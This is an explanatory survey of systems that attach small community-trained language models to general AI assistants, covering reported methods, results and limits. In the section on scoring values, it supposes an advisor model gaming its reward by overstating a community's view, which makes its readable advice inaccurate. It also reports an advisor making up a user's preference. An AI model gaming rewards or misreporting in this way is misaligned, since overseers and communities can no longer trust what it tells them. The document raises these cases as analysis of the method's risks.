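# Community-trained models as plug-ins for general AI assistants

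## What does it mean to plug a community's model into a general assistant?

A large language model is a program that takes some text, gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability, and writes by choosing one token after another. A few companies train the biggest models, and most people use them as general assistants that answer questions about anything. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which the assistant works with smaller language models to answer, each trained on the texts of one community.

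Suppose a user asks whether her city should expand its car-free streets. Software passes the question to six small models. Three were trained on news from the left, centre and right respectively, and three on social media with the same spread. Each model writes a short comment. The software then gives the question and all six comments to a large model, which writes the reply the user reads. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built these six models in *Modular Pluralism*, the central early system of this kind. Here, the large model is the *assistant*, each small model is a *community model*, and the set connected to one assistant is the *pool*.

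### Small models that a group can train, large ones it cannot

A community model can be built by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on a chosen body of text so that its weights (the numbers that determine its output) shift towards that text. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while an adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. *Modular Pluralism* used an adapter method called LoRA, which holds a weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the adapted model computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA learns 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so a group without a data centre can do the training.

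The owner of a general assistant usually keeps the weights private and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens. Outsiders therefore cannot retrain the public assistant or attach an adapter to it, but they can send it text. *Modular Pluralism* requires little more than that, although its method for matching a population's opinions also uses token probabilities.

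### Why an assistant's answers narrow

Developers first train an assistant on a huge amount of text and then *post-train* it to behave well. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers train the assistant further to give answers that score highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the assistant to an "average" preference and treats disagreement between people as noise.

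The arithmetic is actually harsher than averaging. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result: the ideal post-trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base is the model before post-training, r is the score and β is how hard the training pushes. Now let 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer B. The usual scoring model turns that split into a score gap of ln(55/45), about 0.2. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the odds of A become (55/45) to the power β. With β at 10 the model answers A 88% of the time, and with β at 20, 98%. The 45% have nearly vanished, and nobody decided that they should.

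Dierking and colleagues also observed this narrowing. They trained three models towards one side of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also lost the ability to answer from the other side when prompted to. The training was deliberately one-sided, and no commercial assistant is trained this way.

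The best evidence on real assistants comes from Meta. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the Community Alignment dataset. Each person picked a favourite among four replies to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests. Two replies were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was in between, and the fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default reply. In the researchers' example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people want a reply that affirms their faith while others want a secular one.

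The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely on both. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 assistants and had another model place the answers on the same scales. In English, the answers from all 21 were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, but only 41% of the human preference scores fell in that range. Sampling more answers hardly helped. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional answer, or no survival one.

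The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every choice of the default Llama reply. It therefore measures which values people lean towards when they see deliberately contrasting replies, not how many people dislike what assistants write. Still, 21 models lean the same way, which is hard to attribute to one company's habits.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Widening the answers can mean several things, and the field mostly uses the vocabulary of the 2024 roadmap. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) explain it with the car-free streets question in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

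Under *Overton pluralism*, one answer sets out the range of reasonable views: expand the streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep access as it is. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) An answer fails if it leaves out a reasonable view. Under *steerable pluralism*, the user names a perspective, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first, and the answer follows it faithfully. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model's answer probabilities match how opinions are spread in a stated population. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, the model should give each option with the same probability.

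A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An Overton answer can create false balance, and somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable. Steering by group risks stereotyping. Matching a distribution requires choosing a population, and it is unclear which one to choose for an assistant with users everywhere. A match in the overall distribution can also hide errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly but gets both groups wrong.

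### What a community might contribute

Papers in this area use "community" loosely. The six models in the opening example reflect opinions and values, in practice those of American news readers and social media users. *Modular Pluralism* also includes a pool of models for cultural norms, one per continent, which is a very coarse way to define a community. Replacing the first, political pool with the cultural one worsened the match with American survey answers. A community can also contribute specialist knowledge or its language, such as texts in a dialect that large training sets barely contain.

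Facts, norms and opinions have different tests of accuracy. Anyone can check a specialist model's facts against a source. Members of a culture can confirm a norm, though Wu and Bodhwani warn that a country's dominant norm may hide considerable disagreement within it. The only test of an opinion attributed to a group is whether its members would recognise it as theirs. Success with medical knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the same design can represent a religious minority's opinions.

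### From facts to values

The idea began as a way to give a general model more facts. In *Knowledge Card*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 25 small models on different sources, from knowledge graphs to news, and gave their output as background text to Codex, an OpenAI model that outsiders could reach only through an API. They describe knowledge as an "archipelago" and wanted outside groups to contribute small models of their own. In one test, adding a single model trained on news of the 2022 US midterm elections helped Codex answer questions about events after its own training had ended.

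A year later, *Modular Pluralism* applied the same plug-in design to values instead of facts. It argued that the design was practical because outsiders cannot retrain a closed assistant, and because adding another small model is cheap while retraining even an open assistant for every overlooked group is expensive. The assistants in its experiments, including Llama 2 and the version of ChatGPT available at the time, have long been superseded.

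Then came the manifesto. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, argue that any single model underrepresents data, skills and people. Its training data are a snapshot, which goes out of date, omits private and copyrighted texts and drowns small languages in large ones. On skills, they point out that three different models led three major leaderboards in November 2024. As for people, they cite the Western slant of existing models and add a point about power: a small and rather uniform group of developers makes the decisions for everyone else. (Shangbin Feng is first author of all three works, so much of the early case for plug-in models comes from one research group.)

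The position paper sorts the ways models can work together into four levels.

| Level | How the models work together | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| API | A router picks the model that handles a query, or a larger model takes over when a smaller one's answer looks poor | Ordinary outside access |
| Text | One model's written output becomes part of another's input | Ordinary outside access |
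| Logit | Software combines the models' logits, the raw scores that each gives to every possible next token | The scores at every step |
| Weight | Software combines adapters, or merges the weights of several models into one | The weights themselves |

With each level down the table, a community model's influence on the assistant gets deeper and harder to inspect. At the text level, a person can read what each community model contributed, but the position paper acknowledges that once the weights are merged, it is much less clear whose expertise produced what.

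### Could more training of one model do the job?

Community models matter less if developers can close the same gaps by training one model better. Feng and colleagues call that approach a "band-aid" and give different reasons for each kind of gap. For data, they cite the cost of frequent retraining and the need to keep some texts private. For skills, they say that repairing one weakness could damage other abilities. For people, they say that commercial developers have little incentive to fix the gap. That last reason concerns companies' motives, so it leaves open what training could achieve if a company tried. Feng and colleagues also allow that a future single model might close these gaps.

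Recent evidence counts against the premise as a claim about technique, at least for opinions and values. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned single models on the survey answers of many American subgroups and tested them on questions they had not seen. They measured the distance between predicted and real answers by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make them match. The best prompts for the same models left a distance of 0.14 to 0.17. Fine-tuning cut it to about 0.10, compared with 0.285 for a *Modular Pluralism* baseline. Random variation between samples of real respondents accounts for 0.031, and fine-tuning removed a little under half of the rest of the distance left by the best prompts. A large gap remains, but a single fine-tuned model came much closer to the real answers than the pool of community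 models did. The comparison gives the fine-tuned models an advantage, since they were trained on surveys and the community models on other kinds of text.

The evidence on Overton pluralism is more mixed. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a small model for covering many distinct perspectives. It scored 46.7 for coverage, against 39.2 for a rebuilt *Modular Pluralism*. But the training and test questions came from the same collection, and a machine wrote the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed. On an outside benchmark, the small model scored 0.359, below the rebuilt system's 0.389, while a larger model with the same training scored 0.428. For cultural norms, it is at least possible for one model to serve several cultures. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes CultureSPA, in which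 Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a single model to do this.

The damage from post-training also looks repairable. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared models before and after ordinary instruction training on tasks that require adapting to a particular person or distribution. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. A different post-training, on data with many valid answers, usually matched the flexibility of the original model and sometimes improved on it. Dierking and colleagues took a model that they had made almost impossible to steer and briefly trained it to recognise which answer fits which view. Steering then succeeded on over 90% of new questions, while the model largely kept its trained default. (The recognition exercises resembled the steering prompts, which may account for part of the recovery.)

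The worry about side effects is better supported. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) brought a very small model's answers much closer to American survey results, but the model lost its creative ability in a similar exercise with quiz-show answers. Jo also questions *Modular Pluralism* for assuming that each community model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test.

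Zhang and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning failed to move a model towards traditional values when the candidate answers in its training data all resembled one another. When the researchers asked for four replies that reflected diverse values, the same methods could move a model towards any of the four poles, and the tuned versions beat the original on the chosen value about 70–90% of the time. The bottleneck had been the data, so a general model can be tuned towards a community's values. But this blurs the choice between one model and many, because a copy tuned towards traditional values is already close to being a community model.

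The part of the premise that still holds is mostly about who gets to act. All these repairs need someone able and willing to train the model, and a community using a closed assistant cannot count on its owner to be either. The community may also have texts that it would never hand over. Plug-in models solve this problem only for communities that can build them, and Feng and colleagues admit that the people whom assistants serve worst are often the least likely to know how. They suggest software that would turn a few sentences of complaint into a trained model for the community.

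## How can a small model advise a large one in words?

The simplest way to connect a small community model to an assistant is to have software paste the small model's text into the assistant's prompt. Systems built this way differ mainly in what triggers the small model to write and what its builders trained it to do.

### Six comments, three uses

*Modular Pluralism* builds its six community models by adding LoRA adapters to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. It trains each one to predict the next token, in a single pass over its own collection of news or Reddit posts. The left-leaning news model therefore learned to continue left-leaning news articles. It was not trained to answer questions on behalf of left-leaning readers, or to write comments useful to a larger model.

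When a query q arrives, each community model c_i writes a comment m_i = c_i(q) of up to 512 tokens. The software samples tokens at random from each model's probabilities, so a second run would produce different comments. The next step depends on which kind of pluralism the operator wants.

For Overton pluralism, the software sends the assistant the query and all six comments, with the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages". The assistant in effect summarises several documents, without being told where they come from or asked to keep a point from each. One published example concerns taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for harassment. The final answer kept one community model's warning that a ban could push users to more hidden places, but left out another's point that people had used the board to crowdsource solutions for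 natural disasters.

Most of the six comments in this example are short, balanced essays, and a reader would struggle to guess which came from the right-wing models. This may be because Mistral had already post-trained the starting model to behave like an assistant, and a light adapter may not undo that.

For steerable pluralism, the software shows the assistant all six comments, asks it to choose the one that best reflects the perspective the user named, and has it write an answer from that comment. The assistant therefore has to judge which comment sounds most like a low-income respondent, for example, although the community models were supposed to make up for its poor knowledge of such groups. There may also be no suitable model in the pool. The researchers tested steering by religion, race, income and region with the same six political models.

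For distributional pluralism, the comments never meet. The assistant answers the query once per comment, and each time the software records the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Call that distribution d_i. The final result is the weighted average

d = Σ w_i d_i,

where w_i is the weight of community i and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that the assistant gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 after reading the first community's comment, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third, and that the communities have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then the probability of "yes" is

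0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.36.

Equal weights would give 0.53 and turn a "no" majority into a "yes" majority. *Modular Pluralism* suggests weights such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but its experiments used equal weights.

d_i is the assistant's distribution after reading one comment from the community model, not the community model's own opinion. If a community is evenly split and its model happens to write a comment in favour, d_i will lean towards "yes" and won't reflect the half that disagrees. Drawing several comments from each model would help, but it would take more computation.

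The assistant's overconfidence also distorts the result, because post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option. If the assistant in the example had answered 0, 0 and 1 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the result would have been 0.1. The formula would then only add up the weights of the communities whose comments led the assistant to answer "yes". Averaging did make ChatGPT less certain on American survey questions, raising its entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability, from 0.40 to 0.71.

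*Modular Pluralism* estimates that six models of this size add about 10% to the computation of an assistant with 405 billion weights, and that steering adds only 1.7% because it uses a single community model. The 1.7% figure does not fit the paper's procedure, in which all six models write comments before the assistant chooses among them. Both estimates also count only the small models' computation. With six communities, the assistant itself runs once for a summary, twice for steering and six times for a distribution.

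### What commercial APIs still return

Only the averaging mode needs token probabilities, which *Modular Pluralism* treated as part of the access outside users ordinarily have. The paper used gpt-3.5-turbo as "ChatGPT" and an older model, davinci-002, as a substitute for the version before post-training.

That assumption no longer holds for some large models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities, the form in which APIs report token probabilities. Across the wider GPT-6 family, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop any request for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes it answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic lets developers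 use its Claude models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, but that interface ignores requests for log probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

An operator can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In the example above, 100 answers per comment would recover the 0.36 with a typical error of about 0.03, but would take 300 calls. Six communities would need 600 calls for one question, which is tolerable in a study but far too many for a chat. Counting is arguably the better measure for a reasoning model, because such a model largely settles its answer while it reasons, and the probability of the final token mostly reflects a choice it has already made. Alternatively, the operator can use an assistant with open weights, which gives access to every probability.

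### Who decides when the small model speaks?

In *Modular Pluralism*, every community model comments on every query. *Knowledge Card*, the earlier system for facts, offered a choice of two procedures, and the difference matters for values too.

In the *bottom-up* procedure, the specialised models speak first. Each one writes several documents in response to the query. Most will be useless, since a model trained on mathematics has little to offer on a Senate race, so Feng and colleagues put three filters between these documents and the assistant:

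1. A relevance filter turns the query and each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the documents whose vectors point most nearly in the query's direction.
2. A summariser shortens the documents that remain.
3. A factuality filter gives each document two scores, one for whether the summary is faithful to the original and one for whether articles from a Wikipedia search support the claims. It averages them into a single score s, discards everything outside the top few, and draws from the rest with probability proportional to exp(s).

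The last draw deliberately leaves lower-scoring documents a chance of being chosen. If three documents remain with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their chances of coming first are 39%, 35% and 26%. A stricter rule would throw out recent news that is true but not yet supported by Wikipedia. After the draw, the software places the chosen documents before the query, under the label "Knowledge".

In the *top-down* procedure, the assistant decides when to ask for help. The software first shows it examples of questions that it can and cannot answer alone, then gives it the new query followed by "Do you need more information?" If the assistant says no, it answers the query. If it says yes, the system picks a specialised model in one of two ways. In the automatic version, the assistant describes what it needs, and the software matches that description to short descriptions that the contributors wrote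 for their models. In the explicit version, the assistant itself picks from the list of models. The chosen model writes several documents, and the software adds the one with the best factuality score to the prompt. It then asks again whether the assistant needs more information, and the process repeats until the assistant says no.

The results are dated, since the assistant was Codex, but the pattern is still informative. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Codex alone scored 68.3%, bottom-up scored 70.7%, and the better top-down version scored 72.8%. Top-down probably did better because many exam questions need no outside help and extra documents only distract. Bottom-up did best at sorting news articles into four classes, some of them kinds of misinformation, scoring 70.6% against 52.8% for Codex alone. Such articles tend to mix several fields, which may explain the result.

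The methods differed most on the 2022 US midterm elections. In the 88 races where the incumbent was not re-elected, Codex alone, whose training had ended earlier, named the right winner once. Bottom-up got 63 right, automatic top-down 77, and explicit top-down 42. All three methods had the same specialised models available, so the 35-race gap between the two top-down methods came from how they chose among those models.

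The top-down approach also fails when the assistant does not recognise that it needs help. Codex sometimes declined help and then answered wrongly, and later models are not obviously better. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that large models rarely called a small advisor when given the option.

For values, this is a serious weakness. An assistant that is confidently wrong about a religious minority has no sign that it needs help, so it may never consult the communities it understands worst. Bottom-up avoids that problem, but its most important filter has no equivalent for opinions. When Feng and colleagues removed the filters one at a time, losing the factuality filter hurt results most. Values can't be verified against Wikipedia, and trying to do so would probably penalize customs that few people have written about. *Modular Pluralism* has no such filters,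 so every comment reaches the assistant, including any harmful ones.

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, in which a smaller trained model checks each action Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes during a task. The smaller model either lets the action pass or describes a failure it predicts, and after a warning Claude proposes again. With this help, Claude's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% in simulated science experiments and from 72.7% to 80.4% on web tasks.

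In a pilot study on the science tasks, an earlier version of the smaller model commented at every step, and success reached 66.7%. When only its warnings were passed on, success was 65.2% and calls to Claude fell from about 37 per task to 27. A community model could likewise object only when the assistant's draft misdescribes the community. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They trained their model by contrasting successful runs with failed ones, and for a question of values somebody would first have to define failure.

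### Training the advisor on the assistant's results

The community models in *Modular Pluralism* were trained to imitate text, without regard to whether their comments improved the assistant's answers. Asawa and colleagues instead train a small model to give advice that improves the large model's answers, a method they call Advisor Models. A first version appeared in 2025, and the results here come from the 2026 revision.

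Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. For each training task, the advisor writes eight different pieces of advice. The assistant then attempts the task eight times, once with each piece, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward r_i. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

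It then adjusts the advisor's weights so that advice with a positive A_i becomes more likely and advice with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A_i is +1.73 for the advice that led to each correct attempt and −0.58 for the other six. Only text passes between the two models, so the method works even if the assistant is available only through an API. The builders need a way to score the final output, but they don't need examples of good advice.

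For hard tasks, the researchers use a three-step version in which the assistant makes an attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the assistant revises. A small model can check an existing answer more easily than it can predict where a larger model will go wrong.

The main expense in training an advisor is calling the assistant. With 200 training tasks, 20 passes and eight pieces of advice per task, training takes 32,000 calls, which the researchers estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They therefore trained their advisors with cheap assistants and attached them to expensive ones. This works because the advice is in ordinary English. One advisor learned how long different users like their reviews to be by training with GPT-4o mini. When attached to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised that model's score on the same task from 0.43 to 0.84. This is useful for communities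 because companies replace their assistants every few months, and a model that advises in words can be used with the next one.

### When the advice helps

The test closest to a community's needs is translation from Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that barely appears in large training sets. The assistant received a Kalamang sentence, along with translations of similar fragments, and had to translate it into English. The reward was chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. A human expert scores 51.6. The dataset had 200 training sentences and 50 test sentences.

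In the other test with a large effect, the assistant received a person's US tax details and the complete filing instructions, and had to calculate the exact amount owed or refunded.

| Test | Assistant | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Kalamang to English (chrF) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Kalamang to English (chrF) | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
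| Taxes (correct answers) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| Taxes (correct answers) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |

In Kalamang, the advisor closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o mini and the human expert. But GPT-5 alone was already slightly better than GPT-4o mini with the advisor, and adding the same advisor to GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points, a statistically significant improvement (p ≈ 0.03). Asawa and colleagues explain that GPT-5 had already filled most of the knowledge gap by itself. They expect that training the advisor with GPT-5 directly would have worked better, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

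This result is a warning to language communities about timing, because a newer assistant can make most of their model's help unnecessary. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The test also covers translation from Kalamang, which helps outsiders read the language, whereas speakers might care more about an assistant that can write it.

Working without access to the assistant's weights also limits the improvement. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5 7B, directly on Kalamang, and its score rose from 31.2 to 42.4. When they instead left its weights unchanged and trained a smaller advisor for it, the score rose to 39.0, a gain about 70% as large.

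The tax advisor still helped the stronger assistant. GPT-5.2 got a third of the cases wrong even though it was given the full rules, so missing text did not cause the errors. The advisor had presumably learned which mistakes to look for. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the test had only 25 cases, all from the easiest level. An improvement of 18.4 points amounts to between four and five of them.

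Advice can also do harm. Before training, the tax advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. The assistant had already produced answers, and poor comments presumably led it to change some correct ones. In software repair, an untrained advisor meant to make Gemini 2.5 Flash work faster cut the number of steps, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training brought the share back to 61.2% and kept most of the reduction in steps. These untrained advisors were general models with no special knowledge, so they are not equivalent to a model trained on a community's texts. But they show that fluent advice from a weaker model can make a stronger one worse, and a pool trained only to imitate text has not learned to avoid this.

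An advisor also helps little when the assistant is already good at the task. Training one brought no significant improvement on standard mathematics problems, where GPT-4o mini was already strong. Irrelevant advice seems fairly harmless, which is an advantage over retraining the assistant. Advisors trained for review length left their assistants' accuracy on mathematics essentially unchanged.

### Who would score a community's values?

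A tax return has a correct answer and a Kalamang sentence has a reference translation. The nearest thing to values in these experiments is a set of tests on personal taste. In one, five named users each had a secret preferred length for reviews, between 10 and 1,000 words. For a review of L words and a preference of P, the reward was

1 / (1 + |L − P| / P).

The advisor learned only from this reward. One user, Matei, secretly wanted ten words. Before training, the advisor described him as loving detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words, which would have earned about 0.02. After training, it recommended eight to ten words. The average reward across the five users reached 0.94 out of 1.

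Listing users' preferences in the prompt, which might be easier than training an advisor, barely helped in a test with 100 users. When the researchers included everyone's preferred length, GPT-4o mini scored 0.63, compared with 0.62 without the list and 0.85 with a trained advisor. They did not try giving the assistant only the current user's preference, which a simple program could select. Where a community can state what it wants in a few sentences, putting those sentences in the prompt would be the first thing to try.

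The advice for another user, Alex, is more worrying. Alex's only secret preference was for reviews of 1,000 words. After training, the advisor got the length right, but it also claimed that Alex prefers detailed analysis and told the assistant to cover the plot, characters and themes. It made this up, and the training couldn't correct it because the reward measured only length. An advisor for a community could go wrong in the same way, by learning the one trait its reward measures and filling in the rest with a stereotype.

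The reward could measure agreement with a survey of the community. This is easy to compute once the survey exists, but it covers only the questions the pollsters thought to ask, and surveys rarely have a good sample of small communities.

Members could score the assistant's answers themselves, but at one minute per answer, the 32,000 answers in the training run above would take one person 533 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. The usual shortcut is to train a second model on far fewer judgements and have it predict the rest. This could exclude minority views within the community, just as ordinary post-training excludes minority views in the wider public.

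A commercial model could also do the scoring. Asawa and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge whether a review suited a given reading level, which is a reasonable job for it. A general assistant is less suited to judging whether an answer is faithful to a minority's moral outlook, because the community model is meant to correct general assistants on that subject.

*Modular Pluralism* avoids the problem by using a community's texts instead of its members' scores for answers. Somebody still has to choose the texts, and a news archive is an indirect record of what its readers value.

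Even a good reward can encourage inaccurate advice, because it applies only to the assistant's answer. If an assistant tends to water down a community's position, an advisor could get a higher reward by overstating it, so that the assistant's version comes out about right. The answers would improve, but the advice, which is the part members can read and check, would become less accurate. To prevent this, the community would have to score the advice as well as the answers, which roughly doubles the work.

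## How can a contributed model act on the assistant's word choices or weights?

An assistant can misread, dilute or ignore written advice. To avoid this, software can use a community's model to change the scores the assistant gives to possible next tokens, or build the community's training into the weights that produce those scores. These designs mainly suit assistants with open weights or a cooperative owner.

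### Adding a small model's training to a large model's scores

The softmax function turns a model's logits, its raw scores for the next token, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the total. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, change the logits just before that step. Their method, proxy-tuning, uses two versions of a small model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The large model and both small ones score the same unfinished text, and software computes

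s = s_large + α · (s_tuned − s_untuned),

where α sets the strength of the adjustment and is normally 1.

Suppose a religious community has tuned a small model on its own texts. The sentence so far is "After a death, many people find comfort in", and the next word can only be "friends" or "prayer".

| | "friends" | "prayer" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Small model, tuned | 1.5 | 2.0 |
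| Small model, untuned | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Large + tuned − untuned | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The probability of "prayer" rises from 27% to 62%. It would be 44% with α at 0.5 and 88% with α at 2, so an operator can raise or lower the community's influence without retraining anything.

The subtraction isolates what the community's texts changed. The small model's general habits and knowledge gaps appear in both versions, so they largely cancel. If the software added the tuned model's scores to the large model's without the subtraction, the totals would be 3.5 and 3.0, and "prayer" would reach only 38%.

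In the main experiment, a pair of Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights each steered the untuned 70-billion version towards behaving like a chat assistant. On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and the one that Meta had tuned directly, but the results varied widely by task. The share of toxic continuations fell from 67.4% to zero, the same as for Meta's version. On school maths problems, the score rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, only about half of the way to the 51.8% that Meta's version scored.

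Adding a larger model does not always help, either. A small model specialised in code solved 68.9% of a set of programming problems on its own, while the 13-billion-parameter model solved 65.7% with the small model's help. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general training is of little use once a model has specialised. A community with a very specialised need might therefore do better using only its own model.

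Newer models have long since replaced all of these, and none of the tests involved opinions or cultural norms. The closest evidence is about which tokens proxy-tuning changed. On open-ended requests, it changed the top-ranked token at about 17% of positions, most often near the start of the answer. On questions that invite a false belief, it mostly promoted words that frame an answer, such as "While" or the "There" in "There is no scientific…". Values may well show up in such framing, but nobody has shown that a community's views transfer this way.

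The method extends to several communities by adding one difference for each, but opposing differences can cancel. If one community's training adds 1.5 to "prayer" and another's subtracts 1.5, the assistant returns to its default of 27%. For steerable pluralism, the operator can avoid this by applying only the difference for the perspective the user named. For a survey question, the software can average the communities' separate probabilities, as in *Modular Pluralism*. In this example, the probabilities are 62% and 8%, and their average is 35%.

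Access is the main obstacle. Proxy-tuning needs the score of every token at every step, but the strongest commercial models return no token probabilities. In 2024, GPT-3.5 did return some, but only the top five, and it could not continue a partly written answer. Liu and colleagues therefore tested proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 only with multiple-choice questions about recent news, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. That was close to a best case, because they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions.

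The models must also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their scores refer to different tokens. Running the three models one after another made the 13-billion-parameter model about 2.4 times slower and the 70-billion-parameter model about 1.5 times slower. A pilot version that ran them in parallel removed most of the delay but used three processors instead of one.

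### Why merging can blur disagreement

An operator with access to the assistant's weights can attach a community's adapter directly. If the adapters stay separate, the software can load only the one needed for a request, and the others have no effect on the answer. The operator can also merge the adapters into one set of weights, most simply by averaging them. The merged model takes no more compute to run than the original, and users don't have to name a community.

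Averaging the weights of two community-trained models weakens their contributions even when they do not conflict. If community A's training raises a weight by 0.4 and community B's does not change it, the average change is 0.2. If B's training instead lowers it by 0.4, the average change is zero. This example is simplified, since no single weight in a real model stores an opinion.

Some merging methods try to prevent the cancellation. TIES, for example, keeps only the changes that agree with the dominant direction for each weight. If nine adapters raise a weight and one lowers it by a similar amount, TIES discards the decrease. This is a sensible way to combine nine maths models with a noisy tenth, but when the adapters come from different communities, it is majority rule again, which pluralistic systems are supposed to avoid.

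Averaging works less well the further the models have moved apart. In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different common-sense quizzes. The averaged model scored 80.5% across the three quizzes, compared with 67.6% for the original. They also tuned image classifiers on pets, flowers and satellite photographs, which have much less in common. Averaging these classifiers reached only 74.2%, while a design that kept them separate reached 92.9%.

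Longer training before merging can ruin the merged model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged models that had specialised in maths, code, tool use and safety. When the maths and code models had first been trained for longer on large datasets, the merged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the model they all started from. These tests measured skill, and models from two communities that disagree about values might have quite similar weights. But the results give no reason to expect an average to preserve both communities' views.

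### Separate adapters for different cultures

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuMA* that a single set of weights drifts towards a "diluted middle" when it has to fit conflicting values. They call this mean collapse. They instead give one model eight LoRA adapters and a router, a small learned component that chooses two of the adapters for each token.

The router works with the text and with a description of the user, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A separate model turns the description into a vector e, which the software joins to h, the assistant's internal representation of the current token. The router multiplies the joined vector by a learned matrix to get a score for each adapter, and softmax turns the two highest scores into weights g_i. The layer then computes

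h′ = W₀h + Σ g_i B_i A_i h,

where W₀ is the frozen original and B_i A_i is adapter i. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get answers from different adapters.

In one test, the model had to predict how people with a given profile had answered the World Values Survey. The distance column uses the same kind of measure as Suh and colleagues' survey tests, so lower is better. All rows use Qwen3-8B.

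| Method | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the person | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| Full fine-tuning of one set of weights | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA (several adapters, chosen by text only) | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA without the profile in its router | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |

Adding the profile to the router raised accuracy by 3.6 points, most of CuMA's lead over full fine-tuning. On the Community Alignment data, a GPT-4o judge preferred the best CuMA version's replies to the original model's replies 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for full fine-tuning.

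The explanation is weaker than the results. The proof of mean collapse assumes a model that can represent only one peak, like a bell curve, whereas a language model can give high probability to two opposite answers. Sun and colleagues also cite CuMA's lower entropy as a sign that it has stopped hedging, but a faithful model should be uncertain when a group is divided. The shorter distance to the survey answers is better evidence.

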